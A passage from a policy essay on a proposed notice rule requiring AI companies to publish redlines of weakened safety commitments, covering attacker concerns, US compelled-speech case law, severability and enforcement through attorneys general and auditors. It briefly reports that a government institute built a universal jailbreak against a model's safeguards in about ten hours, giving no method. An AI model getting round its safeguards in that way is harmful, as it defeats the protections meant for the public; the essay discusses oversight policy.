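Companies may object that a redline could help attackers, for example by revealing the exact pattern a filter uses to detect questions about nerve agents. The clause could let companies omit such details, provided they say what kind of detail they left out and show the auditor the full text. Companies already know how to describe safeguards without giving these details away. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI summarized its internal safeguards report and withheld information that attackers could use. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only about ten hours of manual work to develop a universal jailbreak, without explaining how the jailbreak worked.

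Attackers could also use advance notice that a safeguard will end to plan their return. That is a real drawback, but they would find out soon after the safeguard ended anyway, and the notice would give security staff at other organisations a month to prepare.

In the United States, a company could challenge the clause as compelled speech. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A redline of the company's own text fits that description fairly well. The list of commitments is a little easier to challenge, because the company must judge which ones it has weakened.

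The duty to give reasons is legally the weakest part of a notice rule. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that California probably couldn't make licensed pregnancy clinics tell patients about state services that included abortion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined and moderated subjects such as hate speech. An AI company could argue that having to explain why it now accepts military customers would similarly force it to take a public position on a political controversy.

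Legislators could make the duty to give reasons severable, so that a court could strike it down without voiding the rest of the clause. Journalists could still see what had changed in the redline and ask the company why. The 30-day wait is easier to defend because it limits when a company may act on a weaker rule, not what it may say about it. The wait might be more vulnerable for a behaviour document, since the company could argue that the document shapes what its models write, so the wait regulates speech.

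### Who would enforce it?

A notice rule would be easier to enforce than most safety rules. To prove that a company had skipped notice, a state attorney general would mostly need the old text, the new text and the dates, and nobody would have to decide whether a model was dangerous. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project could supply much of the evidence, as they did in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The dispute also shows the limits of relying on an attorney general, because the office may never say whether it is investigating.

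Settling disputes over interpretation, private contracts and training requires someone with access to the company. Gallagher points to financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting standards and the SEC oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. No such system exists for AI, although an institute called AVERI is starting to build ways to verify companies' claims.

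Gallagher warns that audits achieve little if the standard is hollow. An auditor of notice would face that problem whenever a company's promises were vague, but could still check whether the company had recorded and announced its changes. Companies would probably pay their own auditors, as they do for financial audits, which would give the auditors a reason to be lenient. The law could let the attorney general approve and dismiss auditors, and could require auditors to report violations to that office as well as to the company's board.
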